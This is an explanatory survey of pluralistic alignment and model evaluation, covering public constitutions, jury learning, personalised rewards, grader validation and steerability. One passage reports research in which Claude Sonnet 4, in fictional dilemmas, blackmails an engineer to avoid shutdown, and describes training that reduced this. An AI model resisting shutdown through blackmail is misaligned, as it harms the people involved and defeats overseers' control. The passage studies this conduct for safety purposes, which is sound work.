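Principles written by a developer reflect the developer's values. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the American public for principles instead. They recruited 1,002 adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on one another's statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training could not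 fulfil, which left 275 statements.

A program sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions, one almost twice the size of the other. To stop the larger group from deciding everything, the researchers ranked each statement s by its group-aware consensus, the product of the agreement rates in the two groups:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If group A makes up 65% of voters, and 90% of A and 40% of B agree with a statement, almost 73% of all voters agree with it but its score is only 0.36. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The researchers used a cut-off of 0.723, which gave the public constitution as many separate ideas as the one Anthropic was then using. They merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions, and trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

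About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on general knowledge and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, though raters judged it slightly less harmless.

It also reflected Americans' political opinions less well than the standard model, by 2 to 3 points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it more often declined to give political opinions, which people who ask for impartiality might want. A model can therefore follow the public's principles without sharing its opinions.

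The public did not control the whole process. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, chose the cut-off and left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. They also had no direct measure of whether the model followed any of the principles. A later project, *Chain of Alignment* (2024), aims to combine the public's will with experts' knowledge.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Group-aware consensus keeps the principles both groups accept and drops the rest. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model could respond to questions on which people remain divided. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

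- Overton pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable views. The model would describe the cases for expanding broadly, for expanding with exemptions, and for keeping things as they are.
- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a perspective that the user specifies, such as one that puts access for people with limited mobility first.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a population does. If residents split 50, 30 and 20% between the three positions, so would the model's answers.

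The right choice depends on the user. A resident who is still deciding probably needs the range of views, while a planner who wants to predict a survey needs the proportions. Each approach also has risks. A model that lists every view can make a fringe one look respectable, a model that answers for a named group can fall back on stereotypes, and a model that copies a population will repeat its harmful opinions.

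Training on comparisons seems to make models' answers less varied. Sorensen and colleagues compared the distribution of models' answers to a set of survey questions with that of Americans' answers, using a distance that is 0 when the two are identical. For Gemma 7B, the distance rose from 0.36 before this training to 0.52 after, and for Llama 2 13B it rose from 0.37 to 0.53. For GPT-3, it barely changed. These models are now old, but the much later models that Zhang and colleagues studied also gave similar answers to one another.

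A model can match the preferences of a whole population and still be wrong about the groups in it. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two percentages still predicts the correct overall figure of 50%.

Some systems present several views by combining the outputs of models trained for different communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to present several views on its own.

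### Choosing a jury

A program that removes abusive comments has to keep or delete each one, so it can't present a range of views. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the people who run such a program decide whose judgment it should follow. The paper used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Raters disagreed 36% of the time even on whether a comment was toxic at all. An ordinary classifier learns one answer per comment, which usually reflects the largest group's view.

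Their network instead predicts how each of the 17,280 raters would score a new comment, using the text, the rater's record and traits such as gender, race and politics. A moderator specifies a jury of 12, for instance six women and six men. The program fills the seats with matching raters and averages their predicted scores. It repeats this with other matching raters and reports the median of the averages. A comment with an average above 1 counts as toxic.

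Suppose every woman on a jury would rate a comment 1.6 for toxicity and every man 0.6. Six women and six men average 1.1, so the comment is toxic. With five women and seven men the average is 1.02, which is still toxic, but with four women and eight men it is 0.93, and the decision reverses. The program can search for the smallest change to the jury that reverses the decision and show it to the moderator.

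On the scale from 0 to 4, the ordinary classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 on average. Adding the rater's demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the rater's own past ratings reduced it further to 0.61. Past ratings therefore improved the predictions much more than demographic groups did. The ordinary classifier's error was largest for Black raters, at 1.12, and the jury model reduced it to 0.65.

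Eighteen people who moderate online communities then chose juries for an imaginary platform. Compared with the original raters, their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Changing the jury changed 14% of the decisions. This shows that many decisions had depended on a mix of raters that nobody chose, though it doesn't show that the new decisions were better.

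The list of jurors is easy to read and to challenge, for example by someone who wants more conservatives on it. The votes are harder to challenge because a network predicts them, and the people whose votes it predicts never see the comment.

### A reward for each person

For private conversations, there may be no need for a jury at all. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each person i their own reward:

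rᵢ(x, y) = φ(x, y) · θᵢ

Here φ lists the features of an answer y to a prompt x, and θᵢ lists how much person i values each feature. Suppose the features are religious and practical content, so a religious reply has φ = (1, 0) and a practical one has φ = (0, 1). A user with θ = (2, 0.5) gives these replies rewards of 2 and 0.5, and by the Bradley-Terry formula picks the religious one with probability 0.82. A user with θ = (−1, 0.5) picks it with probability 0.18. Averaging the two θs gives (0.5, 0.5), which assigns both replies the same reward, so the users' opposing preferences cancel out. The paper's question is whether a model can infer a new person's θ from a few of their choices.

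Recording which rater made each choice is important. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the hidden types of rater in a dataset requires rankings of three or more answers, rather than choices between two. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a simpler way to spot disagreement. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, and a wide range indicates disagreement. On data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, the method detected the conflict without the two standards being specified in advance.

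Fitting rewards to individuals remained difficult in 2026. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of answers that are equally good in general but differ in how well they meet one user's needs, and finds that the leading models "struggle significantly". In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), the scores from trained reward models correlated at only about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalised answers. Large language models used as judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did about as well.

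That figure may understate what is possible. The reward models were small, and the trained raters agreed only moderately with each other because they were judging answers meant for somebody else. The paper recommends asking the person the answer is for. A slider lets that person express preferences more directly, but only those its designers included.

### Do trained values hold in new situations?

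Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so its values have to carry over to situations it wasn't trained on. Kutasov and colleagues studied this with fictional dilemmas in which a model works on its own and can reach its goal by doing something unethical. In one, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and it has the means to blackmail him. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

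The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate of bad behaviour only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the example replies also explained the ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. But training on cases like the test did not improve the results of separate, broader audits, so it can make a model look safer than it is.

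In another dataset, the user faced a dilemma where breaking a rule would help and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a thoughtful reply based on the constitution. Although the assistant never had to act in these examples, training on them matched the best result on the dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and it did better on the broader audit. The rewriting step described earlier was crucial, as the model misbehaved 19% of the time without it.

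In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour works better than showing it the behaviour alone, and that doing both works best.

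OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same in realistic chat and agent tests as models trained on documents about badly behaved ones. The documents about badly behaved AIs made models behave worse in situations similar to those described, but this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning.

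These findings don't necessarily contradict one another. OpenAI used different documents and a different model, and the methods that worked at Anthropic were the best of many the team tried. Kutasov and colleagues also found that their model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so it had not fully taken on the character in the documents. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't blackmail people, so the experiments leave open whether a contested value, such as how much to defer to a user's religion, would carry over equally well.

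### Individual control and shared limits

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) takes one side of a long-running dispute. Results from PRISM and Community Alignment partly support its position, because any single model will disappoint many people. People also have a reasonable claim to decide how a chatbot comforts them or how much it jokes. Most who favour personal control still accept some limits. Sorensen and colleagues, for instance, want models that users can adapt within an acceptable range, and give hate speech as an example of what might fall outside it.

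The case for individual control is strongest when the consequences fall on the person who chooses. A spam filter's threshold mostly affects the owner of the inbox, while a threshold for abusive comments affects everyone who reads the comments or is targeted by them. Kirk and colleagues warn that some preferences go against other people's interests or the user's own. People may want a chatbot that seems human, for example, despite evidence of harm. Similarly, in the month-long experiment with warm and cold chatbots, people found the warm ones more engaging but grew sadder with them.

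Personalisation is likely to make chatbots flatter their users. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equally good, a user has a 70% chance of picking the one that agrees with them. A reward model fitted to that user will add ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to the score of an answer that agrees, and a chatbot trained on it will agree more often. A shared reward model has the same weakness if most people like agreement, but it also reflects the choices of people who prefer objections. Developers could refuse to personalise this trait or use persona vectors to suppress it, but flattery is hard to separate from agreement with a user who is right.

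Personalisation can also reinforce bias. If a system has little data about someone, it may judge them by their group, as when TalkTuner's chatbot shortened a holiday for a user it inferred to be poor. The jury experiment suggests that a person's own choices are a better guide, but collecting them reduces privacy. The typical Community Alignment rater made 67 comparisons, and a similar record of someone's everyday conversations could reveal their religion, politics and health. Kirk and colleagues replaced participants' names with codes and searched the data for personal details, but acknowledge that a privacy risk remains because the conversations are sensitive.

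There is also disagreement about who counts as a user. Anthropic lists three parties whose instructions Claude has to weigh: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the people who use those products. Someone who applies for a job through an employer's chatbot is a user, but the employer is the customer. The list leaves out people who are affected by a model's output but don't use the model, such as the target of an abusive comment, although a jury can include people like them.

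Public input lets more people influence model behaviour, but not everyone. Collective Constitutional AI left out people who hadn't heard of the technology, and PRISM recruited only English speakers who do paid online tasks. Even those who take part can't make a developer act on what they say. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* adds that a public constitution is a form of majority rule, so people who are outvoted still need a way to adapt the model for themselves.

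## Evaluating a model by its users' knowledge and values

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on a fixed test set, whose examples they kept out of training and whose labels they treat as correct. A high score doesn't show that the model reasons or behaves as its users would want. A model can even score higher by relying on a shortcut that also occurs in the test images, as the chest X-ray model did with support devices. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although mistaking a truck for the sky is far more dangerous on the road than mistaking it for a bus. And accuracy can't be measured for outputs that have no correct label, such as a reply to a grieving person.

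Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on a small group. Suppose 2% of the medical notes in a test set come from maternity clinics, and a model gets half of these right and 95% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 94.1%, and correcting every mistake on the maternity notes would add only one percentage point.

### Does the model use the evidence a person would use?

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, compare the part of an input that a model relied on with the part that a person marked as relevant. Let G be the pixels or words the person marked and S the ones that an attribution method picks out. The comparison gives three scores between 0 and 1:

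IoU (intersection over union) = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|

saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|

Here |G ∩ S| is the number of pixels in both sets and |G ∪ S| is the number in at least one. Suppose a dermatologist outlines a mole that covers 20 squares of a photograph. The model's heat map highlights 10 squares, 8 of them on the mole, so 22 squares are in at least one set. The IoU is 8/22 (0.36), the ground truth coverage is 8/20 (0.4), and the saliency coverage is 8/10 (0.8). The model relied mostly on the mole but used less than half of it.

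Combining the scores with whether the model was right gives eight patterns, which users can sort and filter instead of opening heat maps one by one.

| Overlap | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | Context dependent | Context confusion |
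| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |

"Sufficient context" covers a model recognising a snowmobile by the rider's helmet, and "distractor" covers a model labelling a moped "church" because of the building behind it. "Confuser" often points to a bad label, as when the model predicts "motor scooter" and the dataset's label is "moped".

Boggust and colleagues spent half an hour going through these patterns with a dermatologist, using a melanoma classifier whose accuracy was 82% with both classes weighted equally. The dermatologist began to trust the model after seeing correct diagnoses based on the mole. But in many other cases, the model had relied on skin away from the mole, or on marks that appeared only in photographs of benign moles. The dermatologist could tolerate a few such cases, but after seeing so many said, "I would discard the model."

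The scores have several weaknesses. Someone has to mark the inputs, and people usually outline the object itself, which isn't always the evidence they use. They may need to see the rink to know that a small black disc is a hockey puck. Faults in the attribution method, including those that sanity checks expose, also affect the scores. Soft, continuous heat maps tend to score higher than speckled ones, so scores are comparable only within one method.

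The size of the highlighted area can be arbitrary too. For the moles, the researchers used LIME's five highest-ranked patches. If a large mole covered twelve patches of equal size, the ground truth coverage could not exceed 5/12, even for a model that used the whole mole. Overlap also shows only where the evidence was, so it doesn't reveal how the model used that evidence.

### Are its mistakes ones a person might make?

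Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024), in *Abstraction Alignment*, look at what a model confuses instead of where it looks. They assume that a model confuses things it treats as similar, and they check whether people would also group those things together. For this they need a hierarchy that people have already made, such as one that puts oaks and maples under "tree". The program takes the probability that the model gives each class and adds these up for each group. It measures confusion at each level by the entropy

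H = −Σ v ln v

where v is the probability of each concept at that level. H is 0 when one concept has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. The abstraction match is the drop in H from one level to the next one up, averaged over many inputs.

Suppose a model divides its probability 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 between three classes for each of three photographs.

| Classes, from most to least likely | Confusion between classes | Confusion between groups | Share resolved |
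|---|---|---|---|
| Oak, maple, willow | 0.95 | 0 | 100% |
| Shark, whale, dolphin | 0.95 | 0.67 | 29% |
| Elephant, mushroom, bottle | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0% |

The model is equally uncertain about each photograph, but it at least recognizes a tree in the first. Its output for the third suggests that it has learned an odd association, perhaps between things that are grey.

Boggust and colleagues applied the method to an image classifier with 67.7% accuracy. In nearly half of its decisions, the classifier had high confidence in one class or at least in one group, and these decisions contained only 18% of its mistakes. In almost a quarter, its confidence was split among four or more unrelated concepts, and these contained half of its mistakes, so most of its mistakes did not come from confusing closely related classes.

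The hierarchy can also cause a poor score. The second photograph gets one because biologists class sharks as fish and whales as mammals, a distinction that is hard to see in a picture 32 pixels wide. The dataset's designers also gave every group exactly five members, which split vehicles arbitrarily into two groups.

Four experts in medical coding used the same method to examine a dataset instead of a model. The dataset contained 3,372 hospital notes and the disease and procedure codes that staff had assigned to them. The hierarchy was the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The experts found too many codes for "other" and "unspecified" conditions, which good coders avoid by asking the doctor for details. A model tested on these notes scores higher if it copies the vague codes, even though the experts object to them. Some of the vagueness came from the classification,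 and its next edition made many codes more specific.

The method reveals little about decisions in which the model is very confident, because it works from the model's uncertainty. It also measures agreement with one official hierarchy, and an individual doctor may reasonably disagree with that hierarchy. The researchers did not compare the method with other ways of auditing a model or a dataset.

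### When the model may know something people don't

A model can be right for reasons that nobody has noticed, yet both methods treat disagreement with people as a warning sign. Cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible edge of a mole, so the dermatologist suggested that a model that uses the surrounding skin might be detecting "really subtle changes that we are not picking up". If so, training the model to ignore that skin would discard a sign of cancer that people had missed.

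The best reply is that researchers should test a model with a low score before judging it. If the surrounding skin carries real signs of cancer, the model should get worse when researchers replace that skin, but stay accurate on photographs from other hospitals. A model that relies on marks found only in benign photographs would also get worse when researchers removed the marks, but it would fail at a hospital where malignant moles have them too. The network that relied on the agar under sugar beet leaves was using a real sign of infection, but that sign doesn't exist in a field.

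This reply doesn't cover every case. The pneumonia model that linked asthma to lower risk might well have passed both tests, because other hospitals also treat asthma patients promptly. Yet acting on its predictions could have ended that prompt treatment. So when people will act on a prediction in ways that change the outcome, accuracy elsewhere isn't enough to justify relying on a surprising reason.

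Agreement with human-marked evidence isn't proof either, since the people who mark it make mistakes. A machine-learning researcher who used *Shared Interest* on beer reviews looked at cases where the model had predicted correctly without using any of the marked words. The researcher found that some of the marks were incomplete, which they had not noticed in earlier work with the same reviews.

### Criteria that change during grading

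Where no fact settles the right answer, users have to supply the standard themselves. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, present EvalGen, a program that helps developers turn their standards for a language model into automatic tests:

1. A language model reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit.
2. It writes several candidate tests for each criterion. Some are short pieces of code, for instance to check a word limit, and others are instructions for a second language model that acts as grader.
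3. While this runs, the developer marks outputs as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, the program keeps the candidate that agrees best with those marks.

Two numbers measure agreement. Coverage, c, is the share of bad outputs that the tests reject, and the false failure rate, f, is the share of good outputs that they reject. The program combines them as

alignment = 2c(1 − f) / (c + 1 − f)

The researchers tried EvalGen on 100 product descriptions, 49 of which they had judged bad. Its four tests caught about 36 of the bad descriptions (a coverage of 0.73) but also rejected about 20 good ones (a false failure rate of 0.39), which gives an alignment of 0.66. A fully automatic program, which chose the criteria without asking anyone, used nine tests and caught about 24 of the bad descriptions, with the same false failure rate. Language models from early 2024 wrote the tests, and current models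 would probably write better ones.

Nine practitioners used EvalGen on a program that listed the well-known people and things mentioned in tweets. Five of them changed their criteria as they graded, adding new ones when they saw mistakes they hadn't thought of and reinterpreting old ones. Two participants at first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," another said. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, where people discover the criteria they need for grading outputs by grading them.

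Participants also meant different things by the same criterion, which became clear only through examples. All nine had a criterion against hashtags. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the program to leave Nike out, and another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same test, which looked for the hash sign, so it suited only the second.

Criteria can drift because participants learn something or because they lower their standards. A participant who notices a new kind of mistake has learned something, but one who starts accepting lists of mostly proper nouns, instead of only proper nouns, may have got used to what the model can do. Either way, scores from before and after the change are not comparable. If 70 lists in 100 contain only proper nouns and another 20 contain mostly proper nouns, relaxing the rule raises the score from 70 to 90 without any change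 in the model. A team that compares two models should therefore settle its criteria on one set of outputs, then grade both models on another.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, since new outputs keep prompting new questions. Their sessions lasted at most 75 minutes, which is too short to test this.

### When a language model does the grading

EvalGen's users found language-model graders harder to trust than code because they could not correct the models as easily. Later results suggest that whether a model is harder to trust depends on what it has to grade.

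Language models are fairly good at judging the general quality of a text. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) had people and a small language model rate the coherence of 100 outputs from each of four models, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.71 to 0.94. Xenos and colleagues (2026) used an automatic judge that also ranked the main steering methods in the same order as people did.

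Model graders seem much worse at judging what suits a particular person, as the correlations of about 0.3 in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* suggest. An experiment can also become circular when the same model chooses the training answers and judges the results, as GPT-4o did in a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues.

People can correct for an imperfect grader if they grade a random sample themselves and work out its c and f. If a share q of all outputs is good, the grader will pass

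q(1 − f) + (1 − q)(1 − c)

Suppose the grader rejects 60% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones, and passes 70% of a new batch. If q is the share of outputs that are good, then 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.7, so q is only 0.6. The correction works for averages but can't identify which outputs the grader got wrong. It also works only if the grader's error rates are the same everywhere, so a group with its own dialect or customs should check the rates on its own outputs.

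### Audits and tests by the people affected

An ordinary test can find only the faults its designers thought of. Audits by end users can find others, such as the shortened holiday that one TalkTuner user noticed. Random testing can easily miss such faults. If a fault affects one request in 100, a test of 50 random requests has a 61% chance of missing it.

When one person discovers a problem, someone still needs to check how often it happens. Suppose people on low incomes collect 100 requests for holiday plans and send each one to a model twice, changing only the stated income. In 30 pairs the poorer traveller gets the shorter holiday, in 10 the richer one does, and in 60 there is no difference. If income had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about 2 of every 1,000 such tests.

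Whether a shorter holiday is a fault depends on what the travellers want, so we still can't tell from the numbers. A rubric can record a group's standards as a list of requirements that a grader checks one by one. The group might require a plan to keep the requested number of days, include a cheaper option, and not deny that direct flights exist. A developer working without this rubric might have rewarded the lower total price and not checked the number of days.

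Experts can identify groups of people that a test leaves out. The managers of national coding standards who examined the hospital notes saw few codes for pregnancy and childbirth, and worried that a model trained on the notes would do badly in specialist clinics. One of them suggested reporting results separately for each type of hospital, which would expose the kind of failure that an overall accuracy of 94.1% conceals. However, the audit was a simulation, and the researchers did not correct the notes or train a model on them, so it doesn't show whether finding such problems leads to a better model.

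### Can people get a model to produce what they want?

A model may be able to write exactly the right text or draw the right picture without its user ever managing to obtain it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two problems. Let r be how much a user values an output, X all possible outputs, S the outputs the model can produce, and h the one the user ends up with. Then

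max over X of r − r(h) = (max over X of r − max over S of r) + (max over S of r − r(h))

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. Suppose the ideal picture would be worth 10 to a user, the best one the model can make is worth 9, and the user ends up with one worth 5. The producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 4, so this user would benefit more from better controls than from a more capable model.

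The second gap is normally impossible to measure, because that requires knowing both what the user wants and the best the model could do. The researchers got round this by generating a picture with the model and asking people to reproduce it with the same model, so the target was known and the model could certainly produce it.

In the main study, 277 people tried to reproduce 554 pictures with ten image generators, making five attempts at each picture. Other people judged 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory and were very satisfied with only 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Poor descriptions were only part of the problem, because in more than half of the cases a person's first prompt described the target better than it described the picture the model made from it.

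Much of the improvement also came from having several tries. The researchers gave a language model each person's first prompt and had it write variations without seeing the target or any result. Judged by the best picture from each set of attempts, these variations achieved 52% of people's improvement when the language model had as many attempts as they did, and 87% when it had 20. A study that lets people try repeatedly and counts only their best result will therefore overstate how well they can steer a model.

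A smaller study with five language models gave similar results. People tried to make a model rewrite a news headline in a given style, and raters were very satisfied with 17% of the rewrites. But participants could not use any new words from the target headline in their prompts, a restriction real users don't face. All of these models are now old, and newer ones follow instructions much better.

Choosing between pictures worked better than rewriting prompts. In a further experiment with 500 people and an early image generator, some participants wrote one prompt and then repeatedly chose between the current picture and two variations of it. A program trained on simulated users decided how different the variations should be. The final picture was closer to the target than the first one 74% of the time, compared with 55% for people who rewrote their prompts, and the average improvement was about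 twice as large. The simulated users had chosen pictures by the same similarity score that was used to measure the results, which may have somewhat inflated the method's advantage. Still, the finding is consistent with the chatbot study by Bo and colleagues, in which calibration worked well.

Steerability should not be the only goal. A model that can draw only one picture is perfectly steerable, because everyone who wants that picture gets it. When Vafa and colleagues restricted a generator's random variation, it became easier to steer but could produce fewer pictures. Their benchmark also assumes that users have a fixed target, whereas EvalGen's users worked out what they wanted by looking at outputs. A user who started out wanting a beach and ended up happy with a forest would fail the benchmark.

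Vafa and colleagues point out that most benchmarks of steering by prompt don't separate the two gaps. When someone fails to get a chatbot to behave as intended, the fault could lie in the prompt or the model. AxBench, for example, measures how well a prompt can introduce a concept, but not how well an ordinary user can write that prompt. Vafa and colleagues cite one earlier study that did observe users. In it, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found that people who were not AI experts struggled to make systematic progress when designing prompts for chatbots.

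Controls over a model's activations need somewhat different measures. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proposes six: whether the control can reach the target behaviour, whether reversing it reverses the effect, how the effect changes with strength, whether feedback can guide the model to a chosen level, what else changes, and whether the control works on new inputs. In the feedback test, a trial succeeds if the final level is within a set tolerance of the target. With a target formality of 0.7 and a tolerance of 0.1, any final level from 0.6 to 0.8 is a success. This test is closer to how a person uses a slider than a test of maximum strength is, although here a program moves the slider.

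### Testing an explanation by acting on it

If part of a model's activations is correctly labelled "yoga", increasing that part should make the model write about yoga. Bhalla and colleagues use this idea to compare explanation methods, each of which translates activations into named features. They increase one feature, translate the result back into activations and let the model continue generating text. The intervention success rate is the share of outputs that then mention the feature's topic, and a separate rating measures how coherent the text remains.

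The tests covered ten topics, such as coffee and San Francisco, on four small language models with 210 open-ended prompts. The most successful methods were the logit lens and the tuned lens. These apply the model's own final step, which scores every word in the vocabulary, to activations from an earlier layer, so each feature is a word. Both lenses succeeded about 50 to 60% of the time while the text remained nearly as coherent as normal. Linear probes did worse, although they had detected every topic with 100% accuracy. Some sparse-autoencoder components had misleading labels; one labelled as references to coffee sometimes responded to beans instead. Asking the model to mention the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of these methods.

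The test favours the lenses because it counts a word in the output, and the lenses work by raising that word's score. No method based on the model's internals was reliable for more complex goals. The logit lens could not make a model write in French, because no single word stands for the language.

A failed intervention doesn't prove that an explanation of a component is false, because the component may respond to the model's input without affecting its output. Intervention is therefore a good test of whether a component can be used to control the model. Checking whether the component detects a particular feature of the input requires a different test, such as whether it is active on texts with that feature and inactive on others.

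### Does the explanation help anyone?

None of these measures shows that an explanation is useful to a person. Doshi-Velez and Kim set out three levels of evaluation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), and researchers still use them.

| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A formula stands in for usefulness | Delete the highlighted pixels and see whether the output changes |
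| Human-grounded | People, often without expertise | A simplified task | Predict a wolf and husky classifier's answers after studying heat maps |
| Application-grounded | People like the intended users | The real task | Diagnose patients with and without the system's explanations |

*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, describes two typical tasks for the middle level, which are predicting a model's output and saying what the output would have been for a different input. According to *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), tests without people suit early work best because they are the easiest to run. But the levels can give conflicting results, as deletion scores and people's predictions did in the experiments by Colin and colleagues.

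Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow complained that researchers also use many different technical measures under different names, in a talk recorded in the research seminar report *Explainability in Focus*. Stumpf recalled that the aims of explainable AI in 2016 included giving people without much knowledge of AI an appropriate level of trust.

Even a good result on a real task doesn't show what people did with an explanation. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do with one. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose with an AI's advice, and the teachers imagined placing students in computer science courses. Everyone looked at a mock-up of the system's screen and described what they would do. The researchers sorted the answers into 12 kinds of information and 60 actions.

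Heat maps and similar displays mostly provide only one of the 12, the connection between the model's inputs and its output. Participants most often mentioned checking the AI's advice against outside sources they trusted, such as medical guidelines or state teaching standards. They also wanted to know who had built the system, what colleagues had decided in similar cases, and how to get help. One doctor said help with a medical question would have to arrive within 20 minutes. A teacher who learned that a system was 95% accurate asked what happened to the other 5%, and whether those people would know how to correct the mistake.

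Mansi and colleagues suggest that developers write down which action each piece of information should lead to, then watch whether users take that action. In their example, the developers of a system that scores children's risk of violence might expect welfare workers to change which cases they investigate. If the workers instead want to discuss a case with a colleague, a more faithful explanation of the score won't help them much, but a summary they can share might.

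The catalogue counts changes of mind as actions, and these made up 2,190 of the roughly 2,660 actions the researchers recorded. One doctor's "action" was to trust the system more. Counting such changes is a reasonable way to describe how people use explanations, but as a measure it is too easy to satisfy, because a misleading display can also increase trust. An evaluation that counts trust as an action should also check whether the advice warranted that trust. The interviews covered only what people said they would do, so researchers still need to find out whether doctors and teachers would take the same actions at work.
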